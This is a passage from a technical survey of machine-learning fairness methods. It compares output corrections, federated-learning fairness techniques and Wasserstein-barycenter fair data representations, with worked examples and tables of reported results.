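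The optimistic and doubtful findings may both be right, but for different fine-tuning data. If the lender's records favour group A, fine-tuning the whole model on them teaches it to favour group A, whatever the upstream developer did. If the records are fairly balanced, or too few to change the model much, more of the upstream work could survive.

None of these tests involved an output correction, which necessarily disappears when the old last layer is replaced. But the tests do weaken the case for building fairness into the weights instead. A downstream lender may lose that fairness anyway, and the Waterbirds results suggest that starting from fairness-constrained weights can make its model less accurate. A lender that starts from unconstrained weights avoids that loss of accuracy and, if it has its applicants' group labels, can fit an output correction to its own new scores.

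## What changes when training is spread over many organisations?

Fine-tuning passes a model from one organisation to the next. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together while each keeps its own records. Banks or hospitals might do this because the law, or competition between them, stops them from pooling their data. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, describe the original procedure, federated averaging, in which a central server coordinates the participants, called clients. Each round has four steps:

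1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own records.
3. Each client sends back its updated weights, but no records.
4. The server averages the weights, and the result is the model for the next round.

A client with more records counts for more in the average. If client k has n_k of the n records,

new weights = sum over all clients of (n_k / n) × client k's weights

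In the experiments described below, each client holds complete records of its own people's features X, groups Z and outcomes Y, whereas the scoring company and the lender held different information about the same applicants. In federated learning of this kind, no organisation bases its decisions on another's corrected outputs, and the client that makes a decision knows the applicant's group, so Xu and Strohmer's objection about composition doesn't apply. But fitting a correction for the whole population would normally require seeing everyone's scores and groups at once, which nobody can do.

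Xu and Strohmer ran no experiment on decentralised learning, but other researchers have since tested several ways of correcting a jointly trained model.

### Fair at each client but unfair overall

Suppose client 1 has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and approves 80% of each. Client 2 has 100 from A and 900 from B, and approves 20% of each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
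| Client 1 approves | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Client 2 approves | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Both together approve | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

Local fairness is fairness within each client's population, and global fairness is fairness over all clients' populations together. Both clients here are locally fair, but the global gap is 48 points, because most of group A applied to the client that approves more people. For two locally fair clients,

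global gap = (A's share at client 1 − B's share at client 1) × (client 1's approval rate − client 2's approval rate)

Here A's share at client 1 is the fraction of all group A applicants who applied there. The gap is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48. It disappears only if both groups are spread over the clients in the same way or both clients approve the same percentage of applicants. With this spread of applicants, the global gap stays within the conventional limit of 10 points only if the two approval rates differ by at most 12.5 points.

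Global fairness doesn't ensure local fairness either. Both clients could approve 50% of group A, while client 1 approves 95% of group B and client 2 approves 45%. If client 1 handled 10% of group B's cases and client 2 handled the rest, each group's overall approval rate would be 50%, but client 1 would still favour group B by 45 percentage points.

The clients in the table can't close the global gap without changing how many people each of them approves. Suppose client 1 still approves 800 people and client 2 still approves 200, but both favour group B as much as possible. Client 1 approves all 100 of its applicants from B and 700 from A, and client 2 approves 200 from B and none from A. The overall approval rates are then 70% for A and 30% for B, so a gap of 40 points remains.

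Two competing banks have little reason to change their lending volumes because of a gap that neither creates alone, but a hospital network or a bank with regional branches might have reason to act on such a gap. In *Fairness Is Not Universal*, Zhou and Goel object to the usual focus on global fairness because clients may serve different populations, answer to different laws and need different definitions of fairness. Duan, Tian and colleagues (2024) choose global fairness in *Post-Fair Federated Learning*. They point out that past segregation often ties race closely to neighbourhood, so local fairness at each neighbourhood clinic would not generally produce global fairness.

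### One correction computed by the server

Duan and colleagues describe their method, post-FFL, as the first use of post-processing in federated learning. It extends the group-by-group changes of Hardt and colleagues to many clients. After ordinary training, each client calculates how often each combination of prediction, true outcome and group occurs in its own data. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, there are eight combinations, so each client sends the server eight numbers. The server solves one linear programme covering all the clients, then sends each client its own four probabilities for keeping or changing decisions.

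The programme requires equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) globally. It also requires the model to be equally accurate at every client, a condition the researchers call community fairness. Neither condition requires equal treatment of the groups within a client, so the method doesn't guarantee local fairness.

They tested the method on three datasets. Adult contains American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with PhD holders at one client and everyone else at the other. The second dataset contains hospital records of diabetes patients, divided among seven clients by how the patients were admitted. The third contains skin images, divided among five clients mainly by patients' age. On the census records, the gap between groups in true positive rates fell from 10 to 2 points, and accuracy fell from 85% to 75%. On the diabetes records, the gap fell from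 7 to 2 points and accuracy from 83% to 82%. On the skin images, the gap fell from 8 to 1 points and accuracy from 74% to 58%.

Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from enforcing community fairness. In one census experiment, the strict version lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. When the researchers allowed each client's error rate to differ from the average by up to 4 points, the loss fell to 1.3 points, and the gap in true positive rates was only 0.1 points. A correction that changes predictions at random can rarely make a model more accurate, so it equalises accuracy mainly by making the model less accurate for the clients where it works best.

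FairFed changes the training itself by giving more weight in the average to clients whose local gap is close to the global one. On the census records, it reduced the gap in true positive rates to 1.7 points, compared with 1.6 for post-FFL, and kept more accuracy, 84.6% against 78.0%. However, it widened the difference in accuracy between the two clients from 12.4 to 36.2 points. It also took about 329 seconds to train, compared with about 3 for the ordinary training that post-FFL uses.

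### Letting each client correct its own copy

Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, propose a simpler arrangement in which clients train a shared model without any fairness condition, and then each client uses its own records to fit a correction to its copy. Clients can choose different definitions of fairness or different sensitive attributes, and no client has to share information about anyone's group.

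The researchers divided each of four datasets among four clients, and all clients used Hardt and colleagues' correction for equalized odds. The table gives results for the most uneven division. The gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger, averaged over the clients. For the two medical datasets, accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on people with the condition and its accuracy on people without it.

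| | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, local correction | Gap, FairFed | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, local correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 19.3 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 84.7% | 82.1% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 41.8 | 8.8 | 37.8 | 67.0% | 61.0% |
| Heart recordings | 34.2 | 4.4 | 30.8 | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 6.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 84.6% | 84.4% |

In the 2025 version of the work, the researchers claimed large gains in fairness "with minimal accuracy loss or even accuracy gain". In the later version, they call such steps "only partial remedies". The table supports this more cautious description, since the correction lowered accuracy on the heart recordings by more than 10 points. The researchers also tried retraining the last layer at each client with a fairness penalty, which raised accuracy on those recordings to 80.3% but reduced the gap only to 29.9 points.

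The averages also hide poor results for some clients. On the census records, one client's gap fell only from 32.4 to 21.4 points. On the X-rays, when the data were divided more evenly, the correction raised one client's gap from 5.6 to 8.0 points. A client with few people in some group has little data for estimating that group's error rates, so its correction can easily be inaccurate. Zhou and Goel measured only local gaps, so their results don't rule out a large global gap.

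### Correcting for local and global fairness together

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, combine the two aims by giving each group at each client its own cut-off. For demographic parity, their rule has this form:

cut-off = ½ + global adjustment for the group + local adjustment for the group at that client

A cut-off of ½ makes the fewest errors when the score is an accurate probability. The server proposes a value for the global adjustment, which is the same at every client. Each client works out its best local adjustment given that value and reports how the global value should change. The server combines these reports into a new proposal. In the experiments, the results settled within ten rounds. The scores, records and local adjustments stay with the client.

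*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to more than two groups and more than two possible outcomes. For the correction, clients again exchange only its global parameters with the server.

The table shows the results for demographic parity with two groups. ENEM contains records from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. There were two clients for the reoffending data and five for the rest. The local gap is the largest gap at any single client.

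| | Accuracy before and after | Largest local gap before and after | Global gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGoFair, census income | 83.8%, 82.1% | 19.2, 4.9 | 17.6, 2.0 |
| LoGoFair, ENEM | 72.7%, 71.1% | 20.3, 2.8 | 19.5, 1.5 |
| LoGoFair, CelebA | 89.3%, 87.1% | 13.1, 3.1 | 14.4, 3.0 |
| FedFACT, census income | 84.5%, 82.7% | 23.1, 2.7 | 17.7, 1.3 |
| FedFACT, ENEM | 72.5%, 71.2% | 21.9, 2.0 | 21.6, 0.6 |
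| FedFACT, CelebA | 89.1%, 87.1% | 13.1, 1.7 | 14.4, 0.9 |
| FedFACT, reoffending | 69.7%, 67.3% | 35.9, 6.4 | 27.7, 1.4 |

Both kinds of gap fell well below 10 points, while accuracy dropped by about 1 to 2.5 points. The conflict between local and global fairness was much milder than in the example with a 48-point gap. When LoGoFair corrected the census model for local fairness alone, the global gap was only 4.7 points. The conflict was probably milder because the researchers created the clients by dividing a single dataset. The clients had different mixes of the two groups, but nothing else gave one client much higher approval rates than another. Approval rates could differ much more between real lenders with different policies.

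FedFACT's second experiment is a harder test, because the relationship between group and outcome also varied across clients. The loss of accuracy rose from 1.8 to 4.0 points on the census records and from 2.4 to 4.7 on the reoffending data, but hardly changed on the other two datasets. The correction still worked, leaving a largest local gap of 6.8 points and a largest global gap of 4.1, both on the reoffending data.

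Zhang and colleagues also built a version of FedFACT that imposes fairness during training. On the reoffending data in the first experiment, it reached an accuracy of 61.2%, compared with 67.3% for the output correction, and both of its gaps were larger. But the output correction had an advantage in this comparison because it uses each person's group when making decisions, and the training version doesn't.

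The number of clients matters less than how much data each one has. Zhang and colleagues tested LoGoFair with 2 to 50 clients and found only small changes in accuracy and global fairness. The largest local gap rose slightly with more clients on two of the three datasets. They attribute this to each client having fewer records for measuring its own gap.

### What has to be refitted

The shared model changes in every round of training, so these methods are applied only after training has finished. If the clients later resume training, everyone's scores can change, and the corrections may need refitting for the same reason as in a single company.

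A new client can disturb global fairness even if the shared model stays the same. Suppose clients 1 and 2 now each approve 50% of both groups, and the global gap is zero. A third client then joins with 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B, and approves 20% of each. The overall approval rate becomes 47.3% for A (520 of 1,100) and 35.8% for B (680 of 1,900). The global gap is now 11.5 points, although the new client is locally fair and the other two still approve 50% of both groups.

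None of the four methods' experiments included a client that joined late, but the way each method works shows what would need refitting:

| | New version of the shared model | New client, same shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Post-FFL | Every client recalculates its eight numbers, and the server solves the programme again | The newcomer sends its eight numbers, and every client may receive new probabilities |
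| Zhou and Goel's local correction | Every client refits its own correction | Only the newcomer fits a correction |
| LoGoFair and FedFACT | The server and clients refit the global and local adjustments | The same, though the old values give a starting point |

The newcomer could instead accept the existing global adjustment and fit only its own local one. That would protect local fairness and require no work from the other clients, but the global gap could drift, as in the example.

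Refitting restores fairness more reliably than it restores accuracy. Duan and colleagues trained the census model six times, varying how much each client trained between exchanges and how many records it used at a time. Post-FFL brought the gap in true positive rates below 2 points every time, but accuracy fell by anywhere from 9.6 to 19.5 points. Clients that retrain a shared model should therefore check both the gap and the loss of accuracy, even if the data is the same.

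All of these experiments used a central server. Zhou and Goel's correction would work just as well without one, because the clients exchange nothing after training. The other methods would need another way to add up the clients' contributions, such as passing a running total from client to client. That seems feasible, but none of the experiments tested it.

### Would a fair representation avoid these problems?

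A fair data representation like Xu and Strohmer's moves each group's data onto a common distribution, the barycenter, before training. In federated learning, no single client knows how each group's data is distributed across all clients. Each client could calculate a barycenter from its own records, but the results may differ between clients.

Take the same two clients and a single feature, income in thousands. For simplicity, suppose that within each client, everyone in the same group earns the same amount.

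| | A at client 1 (900 people) | B at client 1 (100) | A at client 2 (100) | B at client 2 (900) | Overall difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original income | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| Separate barycenter at each client | 59 | 59 | 31 | 31 | 22.4 |
| One barycenter for the pooled groups (averages) | 46.1 | 55 | 35 | 43.9 | 0 |
| One target for every group at every client | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

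With separate barycenters, income no longer indicates a person's group within either client, but most of the overall difference between the groups remains. A barycenter for the pooled groups removes the overall difference but creates a new one within each client, where members of B now have higher values than members of A. The method ranks people within their whole group, so members of B at client 1, who are the best-paid tenth of group B, receive the highest values. The fair representation therefore has the same conflict between local and global fairness as an output correction.

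The last row achieves both by moving every group at every client to the same distribution. In this simplified example, that erases all the information. With real data, people would keep their rank within their own group and client, but the model's outputs would no longer reflect whether one client's applicants were generally better off than another's.

*WassFFed* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a pooled barycenter works better than separate ones, using barycenters of a model's outputs rather than its input data. In every round, each client sends the server its model weights and a coarse histogram of its scores for each group, with random noise added for privacy. The server pools the histograms, calculates one barycenter and sends back instructions for moving each group's scores towards it. Each client then trains with a penalty for scores far from that target, so the method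 changes the training and is not a fair data representation.

The researchers used four clients and four groups defined by race and sex. In the most uneven division of the data, the largest gap in approval rates between any two groups was:

| | No fairness penalty | Separate barycenters | Pooled barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 21.3 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Reoffending | 30.1 | 22.0 | 12.4 |
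| CelebA | 25.1 | 19.7 | 13.1 |

Pooling made a clear difference on the last two datasets, but it lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 0.8 points compared with separate barycenters. Disagreement between the clients can't fully explain pooling's advantage. When the researchers made the clients' populations nearly alike, so that separate barycenters should almost have agreed, about two thirds of the advantage on those datasets remained. Part of the benefit may come from estimating the target with more data.

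Calculating a barycenter of the data itself is harder, because records have many features and their distribution doesn't reduce to a short histogram. Lin and Ruszczyński (2025), in *Federated Calculation of the Free-Support Transportation Barycenter by Single-Loop Dual Decomposition*, show one way to do it without any records leaving the clients, and give fair preprocessing as one motive. A coordinator publishes a list of possible points for the barycenter. Each client replies with one number per point, measuring how useful that point would be for matching its data. The coordinator adds up the replies, keeps the points whose totals exceed a threshold, and sends back the selection. The clients then adjust their numbers and the process repeats. Each client keeps the transport plan for its own records.

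In a test with 1,000 possible points, the method took 24 seconds and came within about 1% of the best result from a standard method that took 115 seconds. The data were artificial two-dimensional clouds of points, and no model was trained on the result, so the test shows that the calculation is feasible but not that it produces fair decisions. Lin and Ruszczyński warn that the coordinator may learn the general shape of a client's data if that client has a large weight, and that uneven data could bias the barycenter.

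Their algorithm also assumes that each client holds one distribution, such as the data of a single group. Salazar and colleagues point out that a real client may hold data from several groups. Clients could treat each of their groups as a separate participant, but the algorithm would then calculate a single target for every group at every client, as in the last row of the income table, rather than a barycenter of the pooled groups.

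A cruder representation that only matches the groups' averages and how their features vary together would be easier to compute. For each group, each client can send the number of people, the sum of each feature, and the sums of the features' squares and pairwise products. With 100 features, that is 5,151 numbers per group. The server can add these up to get the exact pooled averages and measures of how the features vary together. However, groups that match on these measures can still have different distributions, and Xu and Strohmer did not try this calculation across clients.

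Zhou and Goel report one experiment in which clients did transform their data before federated training with FairFed. Each client removed the linear correlation between its features and the sensitive attribute. In the most uneven division of the census records, the gap in error rates was 19.9 points, slightly more than the 19.3 with no fairness measure, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.4%. On the reoffending data, the gap fell only from 41.8 to 40.7. The experiment is a weak test of Xu and Strohmer's proposal, because Zhou and Goel measured equalized odds and the transformation removed only linear correlation. Zhou and Goel also note that FairFed's developers had reported good results from the same combination.

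A pooled representation would still suit a fixed set of clients that often retrain their shared model, because they wouldn't need a new representation while the data stays the same. But when a client joins, the groups' overall distributions change, and so does the barycenter. To keep the representation exact, every client would have to transform its records again, and all of them would have to retrain the shared model. An output correction suits a stable model when new clients keep joining, because the clients could keep the model and refit only the numbers applied to its scores.

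## How does a fair data representation avoid dependence on the model?

The numbers in an output correction describe one model's scores, so they go out of date when the model changes. A fair data representation contains no such numbers, because the data's owner builds it before anyone trains a model. Its guarantee follows from probability theory. If the transformed features are independent of the sensitive attribute, so is anything a model computes from them alone.

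### Why the guarantee covers every model

Write X̃ for the transformed features, and suppose a model approves people with certain values of X̃ and rejects everyone else. Its approval rate in group A is the share of group A with one of the approved values. Independence means that X̃ has the same distribution in both groups, so the same share of group B has those values, whichever values they are. The reasoning also works for numerical scores, by counting the people who score above any given level. Farokhi (2021), in *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, states the result for every model f and every output y:

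P(f(X̃) = y | Z = A) = P(f(X̃) = y | Z = B)

Parity does not depend on f being accurate or known in advance. Retraining a model, compressing it, moving its cut-off or averaging it with other models only produces another function of X̃, so parity still holds. It also holds when a second organisation uses the outputs, as long as all of that organisation's other inputs come from the same representation.

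No weaker condition would prevent a gap between the groups for every model. If some value of X̃ were more common in group A than in group B, a model that approved only people with that value would approve a larger share of group A.

In the running example, X = 1 for 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The data owner can apply the familiar correction to the feature instead of the decision, by changing a random quarter of A's ones to zeros and a random third of B's zeros to ones. Then X̃ = 1 for 60% of each group. A lender that approves a share q₁ of people with X̃ = 1 and a share q₀ of the rest has the same approval rate in both groups:

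0.6 × q₁ + 0.4 × q₀

This changes the records of one person in five in each group, just as the output correction changed one decision in five. But when a lender trained its own model on the corrected decisions, the full 40-point gap came back, because the model still used X. If the lender has only X̃, no model it uses can bring the gap back.

The data owner still needs to know every new applicant's group, because it has to transform their records in the same way. A representation therefore moves the need for Z from the lender to whoever prepares the data.

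In practice, transformed features are usually only close to independent of Z. Farokhi measures how close with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one set of values. Farokhi proves that no model's gap exceeds twice the distance between the two groups' transformed features. For approval rates the factor of two is unnecessary, because the feature values a model approves form one of the sets in the definition. A distance of 0.05 therefore limits every model's gap in approval rates to 5 percentage points.

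The same distance limits what an outsider can learn about people's groups. Any method of guessing a person's group from X̃ must be wrong for at least (1 − distance)/2 of the people in at least one of the two groups. When the distance is zero, that is half the people in that group, so the method is no more reliable than a coin toss.

Learned representations of this kind go back at least to Zemel and colleagues, whose 2013 method, Learning Fair Representation, encodes people's data in new variables designed to give parity. Replacing everybody's features with the same number would achieve independence, so the difficulty is keeping the information that helps predict the outcome. Xu and Strohmer sought the representation that keeps as much of that information as parity allows, for both regression and yes-or-no decisions.

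### Dividing the error between data owner and modeller

In their construction, the data owner supplies new features X̃ and, for training, new outcomes Ỹ. Someone else then trains a model f to predict Ỹ from X̃. What counts in the end is how far the predictions are from the true outcomes Y. If "error" means the root of the average squared difference, then

error between Y and f(X̃) ≤ error between Y and E(Ỹ|X̃) + error between E(Ỹ|X̃) and f(X̃)

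Here E(Ỹ|X̃) is the average new outcome among people with the same new features, which is the best possible prediction of Ỹ from X̃. The first term on the right is the loss from the representation. It doesn't contain f, so the data owner can minimise it before anyone has chosen a model. The second term is the loss from learning, which modellers already try to reduce by choosing and tuning their models. With an output correction, the data owner and modellers can't split the work this way, because the correction finds the fair scores closest to one particular model's scores.

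The right-hand side is only an upper limit on the total error, so the representation with the smallest first term is not necessarily the best for a given model. A linear regression, for example, might do better with a representation that loses slightly more information but leaves a relationship closer to a straight line.

### Why the outcomes change too

Xu and Strohmer require the new features X̃ and the conditional expectation E(Ỹ|X̃,Z) each to be independent of the group Z. This expectation is the best prediction of the new outcome Ỹ from the new features and the group.

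The first condition is enough for any model that uses only X̃, but the second is also needed for models that receive Z as well. If members of group A repaid more often in the past than members of group B with the same new features, such a model would learn to score members of group A higher, unless the data owner also changed the training outcomes.

A lender that doesn't use Z doesn't need to change the outcomes to achieve parity, and changing them can only make the best available prediction worse. The most accurate prediction of Y from X̃ is the average true outcome among people with the same X̃.

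The second condition applies to the ideal prediction, not to the trained model, because a condition on the trained model would make the representation depend on the model again. As a result, a model that uses Z and predicts poorly has no guarantee of fairness. Xu and Strohmer consider this a lesser concern because, they argue, an inaccurate model is already seriously unfair. That defence is weak, since many models in use are only moderately accurate. Withholding Z from the modeller would be safer.

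They also describe a weaker and a stronger set of conditions:

| What must be independent of Z | Models covered | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| X̃ | Any model that uses only the new features | Smallest |
| X̃, and also E(Ỹ\|X̃,Z) | The same, plus models that use Z and predict the new outcome well | Intermediate |
| X̃ and Ỹ together | Any model trained on the new data, even if it uses Z | Largest |

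The last version suits a publisher who doesn't know which column of the dataset other people will want to predict. Once the columns are jointly independent of Z, the choice doesn't matter. A model that also receives Z can then learn only chance patterns from it.

### Moving many features at once

The exact solution for the features moves each group's data onto the groups' Wasserstein barycenter, as the output correction does with scores. If the features are continuous, each group's transport map is reversible, so anyone who knows a person's group can recover the original features from the new ones. The transformation therefore removes only the link between the features and the group.

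Xu and Strohmer also state that no other transformation independent of Z keeps more information than the barycenter. This seems too strong. Suppose a feature has the same symmetric distribution around zero in both groups, but high values go with good outcomes in group A and bad outcomes in group B. The barycenter leaves the feature unchanged, so the two patterns cancel out in a model without Z. Reversing the feature's sign in group B would also keep it independent of Z, and would let the model predict well. The barycenter changes the data as little as possible, but this doesn't always keep the most useful information.

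Records with many features have no single ranking, so computing their exact barycenter is expensive. Xu and Strohmer therefore restrict the maps to affine ones, which shift, stretch and rotate a group's data as a whole. Such maps can match the groups' means and covariances (how widely the features vary and how they vary together). Let Σ_A and Σ_B be the groups' covariance matrices, and p_A and p_B their shares of the population. The algorithm has four steps:

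1. Start with any reasonable guess Σ for the common covariance.
2. Replace Σ with p_A (Σ^½ Σ_A Σ^½)^½ + p_B (Σ^½ Σ_B Σ^½)^½, and repeat until it stops changing. The power ½ means a matrix square root.
3. Compute one matrix for each group. For group A it is T_A = Σ_A^(−½) (Σ_A^½ Σ Σ_A^½)^½ Σ_A^(−½).
4. Subtract the group's mean from each record, multiply by the group's matrix, and add the mean of the whole population.

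The outcomes go through similar steps, except that the method matches only the part of the outcome that the new features can predict. For a single outcome, let s_A be the standard deviation of the best linear predictions of Y within group A, and let s be the average of s_A and s_B, weighted by group size. Then, for members of group A,

new outcome = population mean + (s / s_A) × (old outcome − group A's mean)

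This process generally turns the values in a yes-or-no column into fractions. An optional last step converts the fractions into probabilities and uses them to draw a yes or no at random, so two people from the same group with identical records can end up with different values.

### An example with one feature

Suppose groups A and B are equally large. A feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in group A, and mean 6 and standard deviation 4 in group B. With a single feature, the covariance is just the variance, and step 2 multiplies the square root of the current guess by the average standard deviation, which is 3. Starting from a variance of 1, the guesses are 3, 5.2, 6.8 and 7.8, and they approach 9. The barycenter therefore has a standard deviation of 3, and its mean is 8, the mean of the whole population. The maps are

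group A: new value = 8 + 3/2 × (old value − 10)

group B: new value = 8 + 3/4 × (old value − 6)

A value of 12 in group A and a value of 10 in group B both become 11. Each was one standard deviation above its own group's mean, and 11 is one standard deviation above the common mean.

A data owner who doesn't want to lose so much accuracy can move each value only part of the way. For a fraction t between 0 and 1,

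partly corrected value = (1 − t) × old value + t × new value

The table shows the original data, a halfway correction and a full one. The last row gives the approval rates of a lender that approves everyone above 8, assuming that both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).

| | Original | Halfway (t = ½) | Full (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation in A | 10 and 2 | 9 and 2.5 | 8 and 3 |
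| Mean and standard deviation in B | 6 and 4 | 7 and 3.5 | 8 and 3 |
| A value of 12 in A becomes | 12 | 11.5 | 11 |
| A value of 10 in B becomes | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Share above 8 in A and B | 84% and 31% | 66% and 39% | 50% and 50% |

The halfway version reduces this lender's gap from 53 points to 27.

For corrections to outputs, Xu and Strohmer prove that this straight path gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and parity if disparity is defined as the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores. Moving the ideal scores a fraction t of the way leaves a fraction 1 − t of the disparity and adds t² times the extra mean squared error of a full correction. A halfway correction therefore removes half of the disparity but adds only a quarter of the extra error. If the feature in the example were itself the ideal prediction, a full correction would add 5 to the mean squared error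 and a halfway correction 1.25. For data representations, they use the same interpolation to estimate the best trade-off.

### When matching means and covariances is enough

Two normal distributions with the same mean and covariance are identical, so if the data in each group are normally distributed, the affine maps produce exactly the barycenter and the new features are fully independent of Z. This also works when the groups' distributions are shifted and stretched versions of one common shape.

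Other groups can have the same means and covariances but different distributions. Suppose half of group A has a transformed value of 5 and half has 11, while group B's values follow a normal distribution. Both groups can have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, as in the example. A lender that approves everyone above 10 then approves 50% of group A and about 25% of group B.

With the affine version, fairness therefore still depends partly on the model. A linear regression on the new features produces scores with the same mean and the same spread in every group, because these depend only on the means and covariances of its inputs. A neural network or random forest can respond to other differences between the groups, so even its average score may differ between them. Xu and Strohmer recommend the exact barycenter to anyone who needs a strict guarantee and has enough computing power.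 They defend the affine version as simpler, easier to interpret and less likely to overfit the training data.

### How accurate were the resulting models?

Xu and Strohmer tested the affine method on four standard datasets.

| | Outcome to predict | Groups | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women and men | Logistic regression, random forest |
| COMPAS | Violent crime by a defendant | Black and white defendants | Logistic regression, random forest |
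| LSAC | Law students' grades | White and non-white students | Linear regression, neural network |
| CRIME | Crimes per 100,000 residents | Communities above and below 30% Black residents | Linear regression, neural network |

Every test included two uncorrected versions of each model, one trained with the sensitive attribute and one without it. On Adult, leaving out sex already removed much of the disparity. On COMPAS and CRIME, leaving out race made little difference, because the other features carried much of the same information.

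For the two yes-or-no tasks, the researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. They measured unfairness by how far the ratio of the groups' positive rates was from 1. The representation brought this measure close to zero for both models on both datasets while keeping AUC relatively high.

In a comparison with two earlier ways of transforming data, the fair data representation was consistently fairer and more accurate than a 2017 method by Calmon and colleagues. A method by Zemel and colleagues sometimes did about as well as the fair data representation, but users could not predict what balance of accuracy and fairness it would give.

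The comparison with output corrections is in the two regression tasks. The rival there was the exact barycenter correction of Chzhen and colleagues. The researchers measured prediction error by mean squared error, and disparity by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap in approval rates that any single cut-off could produce. The result was a draw:

| | Linear regression | Neural network |
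|---|---|---|
| LSAC | Representation slightly better | Output correction slightly better |
| CRIME | Output correction slightly better | Representation slightly better |

In theory, the exact correction should have done better, since it is optimal when the base model is the best possible predictor. Xu and Strohmer suggest that it sometimes did worse because it matched the training data's distributions too closely, so the resulting maps worked less well on new data. The similar results indicate that the affine shortcut loses little accuracy on data like these. They don't show that representations are more accurate than output corrections, and Xu and Strohmer's affine correction to outputs performed about as well as their representation.

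They also predicted 11 characteristics of each community at once, including house prices, rents and crime, from 87 features. Leaving out race removed almost none of the disparity. The representation and the affine output correction again gave similar results. The exact correction couldn't be used here because it handles only one score at a time.

Xu and Strohmer count the ability to choose a partial correction among the advantages of their representation, but their affine output correction offers the same choice with less training. To trace the trade-off for a neural network using the representation, they had to train a new network at each of 50 levels of correction, and randomness in training made the resulting curve uneven. With the output correction, they trained one network and interpolated its scores, which gave a smooth curve.

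The experiments used two types of model on each dataset, and no experiment passed a model's outputs to a second organisation. The claim that a representation works for any model, and in any chain of models, therefore rests on the independence argument. How well that argument holds in practice depends on how closely the transformed groups match.

### Other ways to build a representation

Better methods for computing barycenters could bring the groups closer than an affine map can. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, start with a cloud of random points and repeatedly move them to reduce their average distance to the groups. Each step uses only a small sample from each group, which makes the method 2 to 50 times faster than older methods that need all the data at once.

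In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, Montesuma (2026) trains a neural network, called BaryFM, to move records to the barycenter. During training, the method estimates points on the barycenter, pairs them with records from each group, and teaches the network the direction and speed that would carry each record to its paired point. The trained network then moves a record to the barycenter in small steps, and stopping early gives a partial correction. It can do this for any weighting of the groups without further training.

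Montesuma tested BaryFM and other barycenter methods by training a logistic regression on the transformed data. The table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the other groups' rate of favourable predictions divided by the privileged group's rate, so a value of 1 means equal rates. Credit contains records of credit-card customers, with sex as the sensitive attribute. NLSY is a long-running American survey, used here to predict above-median income for four groups defined by sex and race.

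| | Adult | COMPAS | Credit | NLSY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80.8%, 0.51 | 69.2%, 0.66 | 80.8%, 0.97 | 83.7%, 0.84 |
| Older method using all the data at once | 78.8%, 1.02 | 67.0%, 1.01 | 80.0%, 1.00 | 81.3%, 0.96 |
| Gradient flow | 78.7%, 1.03 | 65.9%, 0.98 | 77.0%, 0.99 | 81.0%, 1.00 |
| BaryFM | 79.7%, 1.01 | 67.6%, 1.02 | 80.8%, 0.99 | 82.4%, 1.00 |

All three methods brought the average ratio close to 1, and BaryFM lost the least accuracy on every dataset. However, these averages make BaryFM look somewhat fairer than it is. On Adult, its ratio had a standard deviation of 0.168, so a single run could easily miss parity by 15% or more. For the four NLSY groups, the ratio is an average of three comparisons, so one group's advantage can offset another's disadvantage.

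Several other neural methods kept more accuracy but left a noticeable gap, and one made the ratio on Adult worse than it was with the original data. A data owner therefore needs to check that the transformed groups match before promising parity to users. Checking a single logistic regression, as Montesuma did, would not be enough, because a more flexible model could detect differences that a linear one misses.

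Farokhi's method uses a different distance, total variation, to measure how much the data change. It divides the features into a finite number of combinations. For each group, a linear programme then finds how often to replace each combination with each of the others, so that the data change as little as possible while the groups stay within a chosen distance of each other. In a demonstration on nearly 49,000 census records, the method made the joint distribution of education and working hours identical for women and men.

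The programme grows quickly, because k combinations require 2k² unknowns, or two million for 1,000 combinations. Total variation distance also does not measure how far a value moves, so changing someone's working week from 38 hours to 40 counts as much as changing it from 10 to 40.

Unequal group sizes cause a further problem when distances are not squared. Moving the common target away from the larger group's distribution always adds more total change for that group than it can remove for the smaller one. Exact parity therefore requires the least total change when the larger group is left alone and only the smaller one is altered. In the census data, where men outnumber women by about two to one, only the women's records would change. This conflicts with the aim Farokhi describes, which is to move both groups to a compromise. The Wasserstein barycenter avoids the problem because it uses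 squared distances, which penalise one large move more than two moderate ones.

All of these methods alter people's records. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Fair WASP*, point out that this may be unethical or even illegal in fields such as finance and health care. Their method, FairWASP, gives each training record a weight instead. They prove that whole-number weights are as good as any others, so the method amounts to deleting some records and duplicating others, and the result works with any classification method. The weights keep the dataset as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance, subject to a condition on every group and outcome:

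the outcome's share within the group ÷ its share in the original data must lie between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε

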